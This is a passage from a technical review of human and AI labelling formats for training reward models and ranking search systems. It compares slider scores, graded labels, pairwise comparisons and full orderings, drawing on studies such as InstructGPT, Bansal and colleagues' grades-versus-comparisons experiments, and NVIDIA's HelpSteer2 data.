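Roitero describes a repeat of the experiment on the same documents, again with more than 50,000 judgements, in which workers moved a slider from 0 to 100, a scale with 101 levels. A simple average of the raw scores worked better than the rescaled versions the researchers tried, perhaps because the fixed ends gave all workers the same reference points.

The workers used the levels unevenly, giving a 0 or a 100 in 41% of judgements. Of the remaining scores, 32% were multiples of ten, compared with the 9% that an even spread would produce. A 101-level score can hold up to 6.7 bits, but this uneven use lowers the maximum to about 5.1. That is still well above the 2 bits of a four-level grade, though some of those bits will be noise from careless slider movements.

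A scale with a minimum and maximum can also force ties, because a worker who has already given a 0 or a 100 can't score a later document any lower or higher. In 31% of the judgements where this could have happened, the worker repeated a 0 or a 100 already used in the same set. Many of these ties were probably intended. Judging by each document's average score, the worker should have gone lower or higher in about 15% of judgements, or about 9% judging by the earlier magnitude estimates. Most of the repeated scores were zeros, and it seldom matters which of two irrelevant documents is worse.

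The slider scores matched the order of TREC's labels more often than the magnitude estimates did, whether Roitero kept one judgement per document or all ten. In *On the effect of relevance scales in crowdsourcing relevance assessments*, Roitero, Maddalena and Mizzaro (2021) extended the comparison to crowd judgements on two and four levels. They found that workers agreed with experts to a similar degree on all the scales, but agreed more with each other on the finer ones.

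This seems to conflict with Hui and Berberich's results, in which workers agreed more after the top two of three grades were merged. The choice of statistic may explain the difference, since alpha can give partial credit for close scores and their kappa did not. Scores of 70 and 80 are nearly the same judgement on a slider, but they would be opposite judgements on a pass-fail scale with the bar at 75.

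The finer scales did not establish the size of the gaps between grades. With magnitude estimation, the gaps between Sormunen's grades grew towards the top, putting "highly relevant" far above "relevant". With the slider, they shrank towards the top, and the largest gap was between "not relevant" and "marginal". Roitero prefers the slider's pattern because it fits the definitions of the four grades better. But each pattern could be a product of its format, since a slider with an upper limit leaves little room at the top, while a scale without one lets high scores spread out. A reward model trained on such scores with squared error would learn these gaps whether they came from the documents or the format.

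### Effects on the ranking of search systems

The gaps can change which search system looks best. Maddalena and colleagues used the magnitude scores as gains and ranked the TREC-8 systems by nDCG@10. Kendall's tau between this ranking and the one from TREC's pass-fail labels was 0.68, so about 84% of the pairs of systems were in the same order in both.

Another of their tests kept the documents in the same order and changed only the gaps between their gains. They ranked 100 simulated systems, pieced together from real search results, with gains of 0, 1, 2 and 3 for Sormunen's grades, and then again with gains of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Tau between the two rankings was 0.87. The group of systems statistically tied with the best one changed more, with an overlap of only 42%. The simulated systems were all fairly good and the test covered only 12 topics, so small changes could easily reorder them.

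It is harder to tell whether finer labels give a more accurate ranking, because the experts' ranking also depends on a scale. The 2021 comparison found that finer scales consistently gave higher correlations between system rankings, but Roitero's earlier results suggest that the benefit was small. When crowd judgements were reduced to pass-fail labels with one bar for all topics, tau with the experts' ranking was 0.75 to 0.77 for labels from the slider and 0.71 to 0.73 for labels from four grades. These figures come from the methods that set the bar without using other labels. The slider labels therefore put about two more pairs of systems in every hundred in the experts' order. With a separate bar for each topic, the difference nearly disappeared, at 0.70 to 0.72 against 0.69 to 0.70.

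A more practical benefit of slider scores is that a developer can change the threshold for relevance after collecting the labels. For one topic, experts called 34 of 342 documents relevant, while crowd workers with a pass-fail scale passed 197. A developer with slider scores can apply a stricter standard by raising the threshold, which isn't possible with a single worker's pass. The best single threshold for the whole collection was 58, but individual topics often needed very different ones.

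The case for many levels may be stronger when a language model does the judging. *Likert or Not* (2025) tested four models on ten datasets, with each model either scoring documents one at a time or sorting a list. Sorting is usually considered better, but its advantage shrank when the scoring scale had enough levels, and was no longer statistically significant for many combinations of model and dataset. These results do not show that people can use a long scale equally well. Zamolo, Lunardi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Assessors*, have since compared models' judgements on different scales with those of crowds and experts.

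Finer scales added modestly to the cost of each human judgement. Magnitude estimates cost about 3 cents each, compared with about 2 cents for ordinary grades in an earlier crowdsourcing study with fewer checks, and the slider took about as long as magnitude estimation. Repetition adds more to the cost, because the averages in these experiments rest on ten judgements per document. Coarse labels also gain resolution with that many judgements, since the share of ten assessors who pass a document has 11 possible values. With only one judgement per document, a long scale records distinctions that a pass-fail mark would lose, but there is no average to smooth out the noise. In that case, it would be safer to treat the scores as a few broad levels than to train on the exact distance between a 62 and a 67.

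## Labelers who ordered four to nine answers for InstructGPT

Reward learning used comparisons before it was applied to chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on human judgements of video clips. An assessor watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and could prefer one, call them equal, or decline to compare them. Assessors took 3 to 5 seconds per choice on average. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 choices, which took less than an hour to make.

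The researchers chose comparisons because they had found it "much easier" for people to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. They based this on experience and published no agreement rates for the two formats. In their one experiment on the question, a program with access to each clip's true reward replaced the human labelers. It supplied either the reward or the comparison implied by it, so neither kind of label contained errors. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict directly. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither format was consistently better. Grades from 1 to 5 can't vary much in size either, so the Atari result may be the better guide to how grades would perform against comparisons.

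### Grades first, then an ordering

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-known language model trained on full orderings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI called labelers, judged answers to 33,207 training prompts. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI had a labeler put between four and nine answers to each prompt in order. An ordering of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine, so the prompts produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before OpenAI removed the ties.

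In the labelling interface, labelers first took each answer alone, graded its overall quality from 1 to 7, and answered yes-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, made up facts, gave harmful advice or contained violent content. They then dragged the answers into ranks from best to worst. Grading every answer first may have made the orderings more consistent.

OpenAI collected pass-fail marks, grades and orderings from the same people. It trained the reward model on the orderings alone and used the marks and grades to evaluate the finished models. It published no comparison of reward models trained on each format. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model over 100 times its size, which shows that the whole procedure worked but not that orderings were the best format for it.

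The instructions encouraged labelers to tie answers of similar quality, and OpenAI dropped the tied pairs before training. Christiano and colleagues had kept tied pairs, counting each tie as half a preference for each option. Nakano and colleagues later did the same when training a reward model, according to *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025). Keeping ties seems preferable, since a tie is evidence that two scores should be close.

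### Agreement among the labelers

The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). OpenAI also hired a held-out group from the same suppliers, who produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points). OpenAI had screened the first group partly for agreement with its researchers, but this evidently did not make them agree more with each other.

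These rates are close to the 75 to 77% that Carterette and colleagues found for direct comparisons of web pages. They are also close to the 73% agreement among OpenAI's researchers in an earlier project on summaries, where the reward model learned from separate comparisons of two outputs. Asking for a whole ordering did not obviously make the judgements less consistent, although the tasks and people differed. Ouyang and colleagues gave no agreement rate for the 1-to-7 grades, so the consistency of the orderings and the grades can't be compared.

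To save money, the researchers had only one person label each of most of the comparisons. To test whether the reward model had just learned the tastes of particular people, they divided the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the preferences of the group left out, against 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. They were nearly as good at predicting a new labeler's choice as another labeler would have been. A perfect reward model would reach about 84% if all the disagreement between labelers came from independent errors.

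### Thirty-six pairs from one ordering

OpenAI first shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset. The reward model overfitted in a single pass, learning peculiarities of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones.

The dataset held less information than its number of pairs suggests, because pairs from the same ordering are not independent. Nine answers form 36 pairs, and 36 independent two-way choices could hold 36 bits. But nine answers have only 9! = 362,880 possible orders, so an ordering holds at most log₂(9!) ≈ 18.5 bits. The eight pairs of neighbours in the ordering already determine the other 28. A single misplaced answer can also make several pairs wrong, as when a labeler puts the worst answer first and gets all eight of its pairs wrong.

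Pairs from one ordering can be independent if they share no answer. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) splits orderings into such pairs, under a standard model of how people rank. Nine answers give at most four such pairs. Anyone who uses all 36 possible pairs has to "pretend" that they are independent, as *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014) puts it.

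The shuffling made this worse because each of the nine answers occurs in eight pairs. The reward model could therefore update on the same text eight separate times, and OpenAI had found that it overfitted when it saw its data more than once. The solution was to treat all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example, with the loss

L = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where the sum runs over all pairs in the ordering. The model scores each answer once, takes all 36 differences from those nine scores, and learns from them in one update. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps an ordering of nine answers from counting six times as much as an ordering of four. Ouyang and colleagues report much better accuracy on new data, and the method also needs less computing, because the model no longer processes an answer again for every pair.

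### Learning from the whole ordering

A developer can also avoid splitting the ordering. Researchers call a ranking of K items a K-wise comparison, and usually describe it with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer lists. It assumes that the assessor picks the best of all K answers, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The chance of picking an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score:

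P(y₁, y₂, …, y_K) = ∏ₖ exp(r(x, yₖ)) / [exp(r(x, yₖ)) + … + exp(r(x, y_K))]

Suppose that answers A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The assessor has a 67% chance of picking A first and then a 73% chance of picking B over C, so the order A, B, C has a probability of 49%. Treating the three pairs as independent gives nearly the same probability, 0.73 × 0.88 × 0.73, or 47%. But independent pairs would also form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, about 13% of the time. An ordering can't contain a cycle, so the split-pair method assigns some probability to impossible outcomes.

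Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared splitting each ordering into pairs with fitting the whole ordering at once. If people rank as the Plackett-Luce model assumes, both methods approach the true reward as the number of orderings grows, but the estimates from whole orderings vary less. In simulations with 10 to 500 orderings, the whole-ordering method had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine items than with four.

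The theory is further from practice than these simulations suggest. It does not allow ties, and it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, while OpenAI adjusted its entire reward model. The advantage of whole orderings is proved only for large samples. For limited data, Zhu and colleagues' upper bound on the error is worse for whole orderings, with an extra factor of K², though they suspect that a tighter analysis would remove it.

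Splitting an ordering into pairs is riskier if the assessor has ordered only some of the answers. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) finds that splitting complete orderings performs about as well as using them whole. But *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) finds that with partial orderings, giving every available pair equal weight can leave an error that no amount of data removes.

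Experiments have not shown a clear benefit from keeping orderings whole. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested both losses on simulated control tasks and found that the pairwise loss was more stable and did better in most cases. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) describes a similar result from Lee, Yi and Oh, where longer orderings were more efficient in theory but splitting them into pairs worked better in practice. In Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs's own tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna model ordered three, four or five images of a robot arm at work. On each of three tasks, whole orderings of at least one length matched or beat the other methods, but this is a lenient standard because it lets whole orderings use the best of three lengths.

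All this work concerns how to use orderings that a developer already has. A developer planning to collect data can have assessors spend an hour either ordering answers or making separate comparisons. Separate comparisons cover more prompts and repeat less information per pair, but the assessor has to read a new prompt for each one.

### The cost of long orderings

Ouyang and colleagues did not publish how long labelers took to order a set of answers or whether they became less careful with longer lists. Zhu and colleagues cite advice from 2003 to ask people about no more than seven options at a time, and InstructGPT's longest lists exceeded that. A labeler who sorts nine answers only by comparing two at a time may need 19 comparisons, which is far fewer than the 36 possible pairs but still requires a lot of rereading if the answers are long.

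The middle of each ranking is probably the least reliable part. If the quality of nine answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best answer leads the second by 0.55 on average, while the fifth leads the sixth by only 0.27. Labelers are more likely to swap adjacent answers in the middle than at either end. OpenAI's single agreement rate combines these close pairs with easy ones such as first against last, so it doesn't measure how reliable the middle ranks were.

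Evidence from summaries suggests that ordering works well when assessors can see the differences. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) compared how much assessor time orderings and grades needed to give a reliable result. Ordering was more efficient for judging coherence but less efficient for judging repetition, because most of the summaries had little repetition and assessors found them hard to rank. With extra judgements, orderings became as reliable as grades for repetition too.

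In best-worst scaling, the assessor typically sees four items and names only the best and the worst, leaving the middle two unordered. This settles five of the six pairs and gives up to 3.6 bits of information, one less than a full ordering of four. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) collected both best-worst choices and grades on how positive or negative 3,207 English terms are. Rankings from two groups of assessors agreed significantly more closely when they were based on best-worst choices than when they were based on grades.

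The method still takes longer than grading. *Baby Bear* (2024) cites an estimate that best-worst choices take about 4.5 times as long as category labels. In *Crowdsourcing Relative Rankings of Multi-Word Expressions* (2022), a choice took 30 to 40 seconds on average, and ranking 60 phrases required 326 choices. With three votes per choice, the ranking took 8 or 9 hours of work, while experts who labelled the phrases directly needed 15 to 90 minutes each.

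### Full orderings since InstructGPT

Published work from 2025 and 2026 mostly uses pairs of answers. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* names only one later system, ALMoST, that used rankings the way InstructGPT did. Liu and colleagues' 2026 survey describes two answers to the same prompt as the typical input for a reward model. Companies that don't publish their methods may do something else.

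Some developers now collect more detail about two answers instead of ranking many. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains AI agents to handle personal information, had two to six people judge each pair of answers. Each person chose the better answer, marked whether either one leaked sensitive information or left out something relevant, and explained the judgement in writing. InstructGPT's interface also combined relative judgements with yes-no flags, but *PrivacyAlign* also trains on the flags.

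Full human orderings remain useful for testing. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, had people rank eight answers from best to worst for each of 240 prompts with images, to test reward models on more than pairs. For videos, they collected about 94,000 pairwise judgements of answers from 19 models and built rankings from these. The judgements contained cycles, and removing them eliminated 22% of the links in the combined record of wins and losses. An assessor who orders a whole list can't produce such contradictions, but may have the same doubts, which the ranking doesn't record.

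Their training data also included orderings of more than two answers, which made up 35.1% of the 436,000 examples. But the loss used only which answer was best, which is the first step of the Plackett-Luce model. For four answers, that keeps at most 2 of the 4.6 bits in the ordering. Paying people to order the other three answers adds nothing to a reward model trained this way.

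## The same outputs scored alone and compared in pairs

OpenAI collected both grades and orderings for InstructGPT, but did not publish how well a reward model trained on the grades would have done. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was an early attempt to compare the two kinds of training data. The researchers took about 5,200 instructions, mostly questions and short writing tasks, and had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, write five answers to each. Assessors either graded a single answer from 1 to 7, or saw two answers and chose the better one or called them equal. The paper calls these formats ratings and rankings, although each ranking covered only two answers.

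Most of the labels came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model, which supplied 24,600 grades and 46,500 comparisons. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers recorded a tie if its choice changed with the order. Mechanical Turk workers compared a sample of 500 pairs and separately graded the 1,000 answers in them, with four workers judging each item. A different group of 13 workers handled each format, so any difference between the formats' results could be due to the groups.

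### Ties and reversals

The researchers converted the grades into preferences and checked them against the direct comparisons, using the combined judgement of three workers in each format. The two formats gave different results for about 60% of pairs. In most of these cases, one format produced a tie and the other a preference for one output.

| Outcome | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats prefer the same answer | 27.3% | 14.3% |
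| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The formats prefer opposite answers | 14.2% | 8.9% |

For about one pair in seven, people favoured one output when scoring them alone and the other when comparing them. Among pairs with a winner in both formats, the winners differed 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5.

Two answers can both deserve a 6 even if most readers would prefer one of them, so a tie in one format need not contradict a preference in the other. About 80% of answers also scored above 4, which left little room for grades to separate them. Rounding probably added more ties. In their agreement analysis, the researchers averaged three workers' grades and rounded to a whole number, and they seem to have done the same here. Grades of 5, 5 and 6 for one answer and 5, 5 and 4 for another would then both become 5. In the comparisons,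 the button for a tie carried the advice "Use Sparingly". It is therefore unsurprising that 41% of pairs tied when graded and only 31% when compared.

Even so, the two sets of labels agreed only slightly more often than chance. For people, they matched on 40.6% of pairs, while unrelated judgements with the same shares of ties and preferences would match on 33%. This gives a kappa of 0.11, compared with 0.06 for GPT-3.5.

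It is harder to say how much of this is due to the format, because two groups of people would also disagree if they used the same one. Bansal and colleagues tested this for comparisons by checking a fourth worker's choices against the majority of the other three. They agreed 62.7% of the time, counting half when only one side called a tie. Applying the same rule to the table gives 40.6% + 45.0%/2 = 63.1% agreement between formats, so people using different formats agreed about as often as people using the same one. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first includes a single worker's choices, which are noisier than a majority of three. Two majorities should agree more often than that if the format made no difference. The format probably has some effect, but it is much smaller than 60%.

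Most disagreements within a single format also involve ties. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared the same 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a choice. When two people both chose a winner, kappa averaged 0.68. The corresponding kappa between the two formats in Bansal and colleagues' human data is about 0.32. Some of that gap may arise because the later study used answers from six different models, which are likely to differ more than the five Alpaca-7B answers in Bansal and colleagues' data.

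### What assessors notice

The grades and comparisons may have conflicted because the answers were close in quality. The answer with the higher grade led by 1.58 points on average when the comparison also favoured it, and by 1.28 when the comparison favoured the other answer. But random error would produce the same pattern, because it can reverse a small lead more easily.

One of the paper's examples of a conflict looks like this kind of error. Three workers graded one answer 6, 7 and 5, and three graded the other 7, 6 and 7, giving rounded averages of 6 and 7. But the first answer won the pairwise comparison by two votes to one, so a single changed vote would have removed the conflict.

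The other explanation is that assessors pay attention to different things in each format. The researchers had new groups of workers explain their judgements of 50 pairs. For one pair, the instruction was to write a fill-in-the-blank question that followed a long list of rules, and both answers broke several. The graders checked the rules and gave the first answer 4, 4 and 5, and the second 2, 1 and 2. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second. One of them liked that it had turned the task into a riddle, and found the first "kind of boring in comparison".

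Another instruction asked for a description of the video game series Age of Empires, with a long text as input. All three people who compared the two answers chose the one with more detail. That answer had the lower average grade, and one grader gave it a 2 because it "simply copies the input". None of the three people who compared the answers mentioned the copying.

In both cases, the comparison seems to have drawn attention to the differences between the two answers and away from what the instruction required. This is plausible, but a few examples can't establish how common the effect is, and the paper is inconsistent about its direction. In the abstract, people grade denser answers higher but favour accuracy in comparisons, the reverse of the fill-in-the-blank example. Length made no general difference either, since the preferred and rejected answers in the human comparisons both averaged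 49.5 words.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested AI judges for a related weakness. Features that appealed to the judge without improving the answer flipped about 35% of its pairwise preferences, compared with 9% of its absolute scores. Other evidence from AI judges favours comparisons. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found that their model's judgements of robot videos correlated with human labels at 0.55 for pairs and 0.42 for scores, though they did not measure how well people agreed with each other.

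### Grades given side by side

Bansal and colleagues tried a third format to separate the effect of seeing two answers from the effect of the response scale. The assessor saw both answers and graded each from 1 to 7. The order implied by these grades differed from the order implied by the separate grades on 58% of 500 pairs, about as often as the direct comparisons had. The scale was the same both times, so it can't explain the difference. The researchers conclude that assessors focus on different qualities when they can see another answer.

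However, the researchers did not collect the separate grades a second time as a control. A second set might also have differed from the first on a large share of pairs, because many answers were close or tied.

A study of translation offers better evidence because the same people used every format. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had three professional translators judge each translation in three ways. The translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, and, without marking errors, said which of two translations was better and whether it was much better. The researchers converted all the results to preferences or ties and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

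| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked in one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Direct choice between two translations | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Errors marked in two translations side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |

Choosing directly between two translations barely improved agreement. Marking errors with the translations side by side improved it more, at least for German. It also made the marking more consistent. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared an error, translators marked it consistently 68% of the time when they saw the translations side by side and 27% of the time when they saw them separately. All the agreement figures are low, partly because the researchers deliberately paired translation systems of similar quality.

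These results suggest that some of the benefit of comparison comes from seeing a second output, whatever the assessor then records. A developer could have assessors grade two answers side by side, which would keep the information about absolute quality that a preference alone loses. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 project later collected both grades and preferences in one sitting. Song and colleagues estimate, however, that choosing the better of two translations costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time.

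### Reward models judged in their own format

Bansal and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they used labels from GPT-3.5. Their results therefore show how useful the two formats are when an AI model supplies the labels, even where people evaluated the outcome.

For the grades, they rescaled each grade to a number g′ between 0 and 1 and minimised the squared error:

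L = (σ(r(x, y)) − g′)²

For the comparisons, they dropped the ties and used the Bradley-Terry loss. About 47% of GPT-3.5's comparisons were ties, which left roughly 24,600, almost exactly the number of grades. The comparisons had cost $600 and the grades $150.

The researchers then had Alpaca-7B write 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. Assessors judged the selected answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When people compared the answers directly, a randomly chosen Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Answers selected by the reward model trained on grades won 39.2% of the time, and those selected by the one trained on preferences won 45.1%. When people graded the answers separately, the two reward models improved on random choice by about the same amount.

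| Labels used for training | Gain when people compared | Gain when people graded |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Preferences | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

Training on preferences led by 5.9 points in one evaluation and trailed by 0.7 points in the other. With 553 instructions, the margin of error for a difference between two win rates is about 6 points if one treats them as independent samples. The 5.9-point lead is therefore borderline, and the 0.7-point deficit is too small to indicate a real difference.

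The split was clearer when GPT-3.5 was the judge. The researchers repeated the experiment with reward models built on RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller language model. When outputs were graded, the reward model trained on grades had the higher win rate, 47.7% against 42.0%. When outputs were compared in pairs, the one trained on preferences led by 47.3% to 43.9%.

To check whether the loss was responsible, they converted the grades into preferences and trained on them with the Bradley-Terry loss. The resulting model showed the same pattern, leading by 46% to 42% under grading and trailing by 45% to 47.3% under comparison. The labels must therefore cause at least part of the effect. However, GPT-3.5 both produced the labels and served as the judge, so a reward model could do well just by learning how GPT-3.5 behaves in one format.

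This makes it hard to tell which reward model selects better answers, because people have to judge those answers too, either by grading them or by comparing them. If people favour detail when they compare answers, a reward model trained on comparisons will learn to select detailed answers. Other people making comparisons will then approve of its selections, but people who grade them against the instruction may not. The early rankers for web search had a similar problem, since Carterette, Bennett and Chapelle tested them only on preferences. Tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics or code, would provide a measure that doesn't depend on either format, but Bansal and colleagues studied open-ended instructions and caution that results may differ for checkable tasks.

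### Experts who graded and compared the same paintings

Different people judged in each format in *Peering Through Preferences*. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites it as if the same people had used both formats, as they did in its own study. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 works from three genres, with five specialists and 50 paintings per genre. They first graded each painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After two days' rest, they compared 612 pairs per genre on the same five qualities, with ties allowed. While grading, they could look at reference paintings for each grade, which should have helped them use the scale in the same way.

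The experts still used the 1-to-5 scale very differently. One expert's average grade was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81% across experts.

Experts' rankings agreed more when they were based on comparisons than on grades. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for grades. On average, an expert's ranking matched the panel's consensus on 78.7% of pairs when it was based on comparisons and 69.4% when it was based on grades.

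These figures favour comparisons partly because each expert graded a painting only once per quality but compared it with 24 or 25 others, which gave errors a chance to cancel out. A fairer test converts the grades into preferences on the same 612 pairs and measures agreement between experts on single judgements. Fleiss' kappa was then 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for grades. Comparisons had the advantage in 12 of the 15 combinations of genre and quality, but the overall difference was small. Some of it may also come from practice, since the experts already knew the paintings when they began comparing them.

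Comparisons didn't eliminate differences in habit either. Some experts never called a tie, while one did so in 25.7% of comparisons, and those who used more ties agreed less with the consensus. Zhao and colleagues suggest that frequent ties hide real differences in quality. A simpler reason may be that an expert who calls a tie can't match a consensus that picks a winner. Every expert also chose painting A more than half the time, which would point to a position bias if the researchers had randomised the order.

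The comparisons took about 108 expert-hours, and the grades took about 7. One expert's comparisons produced a ranking that correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from all five, while three experts' grades reached 0.910. Comparisons by one expert per genre would take roughly 22 hours in total, and grades from three per genre would take roughly 4. The second correlation is somewhat inflated because the three graders make up more than half of the panel they are measured against. Still, a developer with a fixed budget might do better to collect grades from more people than comparisons from fewer.

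### An order from comparisons, a scale from grades

Zhao and colleagues argue for collecting both formats because each supplies something the other lacks. Comparisons put the paintings in order, but the scores have arbitrary units and no fixed level, for the same reason that a constant cancels in Bradley-Terry training. The experts never compared a landscape with a figure painting, so their comparisons could not show which genre had the better works, but grades can as long as the experts agree on them.

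The researchers therefore chose three to six "anchor" paintings for each combination of genre and quality. These were paintings with average grades near 2, 3 or 4 on which the experts had disagreed least. The researchers fitted a score q to each painting from the comparisons, while pulling the anchors towards their grades, and then converted the scores back to the original scale:

s = 1 + 4σ(aq + b)

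The number a sets the spread of the scores, and b sets their level. Both are fitted to the anchors from all the groups. If a is 1 and b is 0, a painting with q = 0 gets a 3 and one with q = 2 gets a 4.5.

Both of their fitting methods use ties, which Bansal and colleagues had discarded. One, based on the Elo ratings of chess players, counts a tie as half a win for each painting. The other is an extension of Bradley-Terry that the statistician Roger Davidson published in 1970, and it gives ties a probability of their own:

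P(tie) = νe^((q₁+q₂)/2) / [e^q₁ + e^q₂ + νe^((q₁+q₂)/2)]

A larger ν means assessors call ties more readily. With ν = 1, two equally good paintings tie a third of the time, and two paintings whose scores differ by 4 tie 12% of the time.

The two methods' final scores differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale. Without anchors the average difference was 0.28, although the order of the paintings was almost identical. The anchors thus mainly set the scale, as the researchers intended. The close match shows that the scores don't depend much on the fitting method, but it doesn't show that they are right, because both methods used the same judgements.

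Anchoring would be harder to apply to AI answers. The painting study needed only a few anchors for 50 works, but comparing AI answers leaves a separate constant undetermined for each prompt, and a typical preference dataset has just two answers per prompt. The developer would have to grade at least one answer to every prompt, or rely on the reward model to generalize the level from graded prompts to ungraded ones.

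Zhao and colleagues also trained a model to score paintings, using labels that the model itself had produced. They tested three kinds of label against the average of the experts' grades, not the experts' comparisons. Training on the model's own scores gave a rank correlation of 0.48, training on majority votes from its comparisons gave 0.53, and training on scores converted from its comparisons gave 0.62. Labels from comparisons did better even in this test, so the pattern that Bansal and colleagues found does not always hold. But the methods differed in more than format, since labelling the training images took about 31,000 model calls for the best method and 3,000 for the raw scores.

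## Ratings and preferences from the same assessors: the HelpSteer2 data

To find out which format trains the better reward model, a developer needs many human grades and preferences for the same answers. Bansal and colleagues had too few human labels to train on, and the model in the painting study was trained on its own labels. The chip maker NVIDIA came closer to meeting this need in 2024 with HelpSteer2, a public dataset of human judgements of AI answers.

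*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA collected the grades, which it calls ratings. The finished dataset has 10,681 prompts with two answers each. Most of the prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. About 1,000 assessors in the United States rated the answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with at least three people rating each answer. They rated the two answers to a prompt one after the other, so that a much better answer would get a much higher rating.

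The same assessors then compared the two answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published these preferences four months later in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Each assessor marked one answer as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other and wrote a justification. Assessors could reject both answers as invalid, but they could not choose a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences. The guidelines reserved "much better" for large differences, such as a correct answer against an incorrect one, and "slightly better" for minor points or personal taste. If the answers seemed otherwise tied, assessors were supposed to choose the shorter one.

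### Agreement before and after filtering

The researchers coded the six labels as −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3 and measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. In the final data, from which NVIDIA had discarded many of the labels that disagreed, kappa was 0.878 for preferences and 0.791 for helpfulness ratings.

For each pair of answers, NVIDIA kept only the three preferences that were closest together. If these were more than 2 apart, it dropped the pair, which removed about 10% of pairs. It then averaged the three preferences, rounded to the nearest whole number, and dropped the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rounded to zero. The ratings went through a similar process. NVIDIA clarified its guidelines during collection, removed assessors who often disagreed with others, kept the three closest ratings, and dropped prompts where these were more than 2 apart. This process removed about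 half of all the ratings.

| Stage | Helpfulness ratings | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| First or raw labels | 0.465 | 0.489 |
| After clearer guidelines and removal of outlying labels | 0.706 | – |
| After removal of wide disagreements | 0.791 | 0.843 |
| After removal of near-zero averages | – | 0.878 |

The two formats were almost level at the start, but the comparison is rough because the 0.465 figure comes from early in collection, before NVIDIA had clarified the guidelines.

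Filtering of this kind raises kappa even if assessors agree no more than chance. If three assessors pick among the six preference labels at random, kappa is 0. Dropping every pair with labels more than 2 apart raises it to 0.83, and dropping the near-zero averages as well raises it to 0.86. These values are close to NVIDIA's 0.843 and 0.878. NVIDIA's labels were clearly not random, but the evidence for that is the raw kappa and the small number of dropped pairs, not the final kappa. The rule removed only about 10% of NVIDIA's pairs, while it would remove 72% of random ones.

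The rule also raises kappa more for preferences than for ratings. A gap of 2 is a third of the preference scale (−3 to 3) but half of the rating scale (0 to 4), so the same cut-off is stricter for preferences. Three random ratings filtered this way have a kappa of 0.50, compared with 0.83 for three random preferences. So the final preferences would probably have had a higher kappa even if assessors had been equally consistent in both formats.

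Converting the ratings into preferences before any filtering makes the comparison fairer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for HelpSteer2 in *Diverging Preferences*, counting a gap of 1 as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. Kappa was 0.389, compared with 0.489 for the raw preferences. This fits the modest advantage for direct comparisons in the studies of web pages and paintings, although the two kappas were calculated on slightly different scales. Agreement may differ more between projects than between these two methods. In MultiPref, another dataset in the same paper, four people directly labelled the strength of their preference for each pair, with ties allowed, and kappa was only 0.268.

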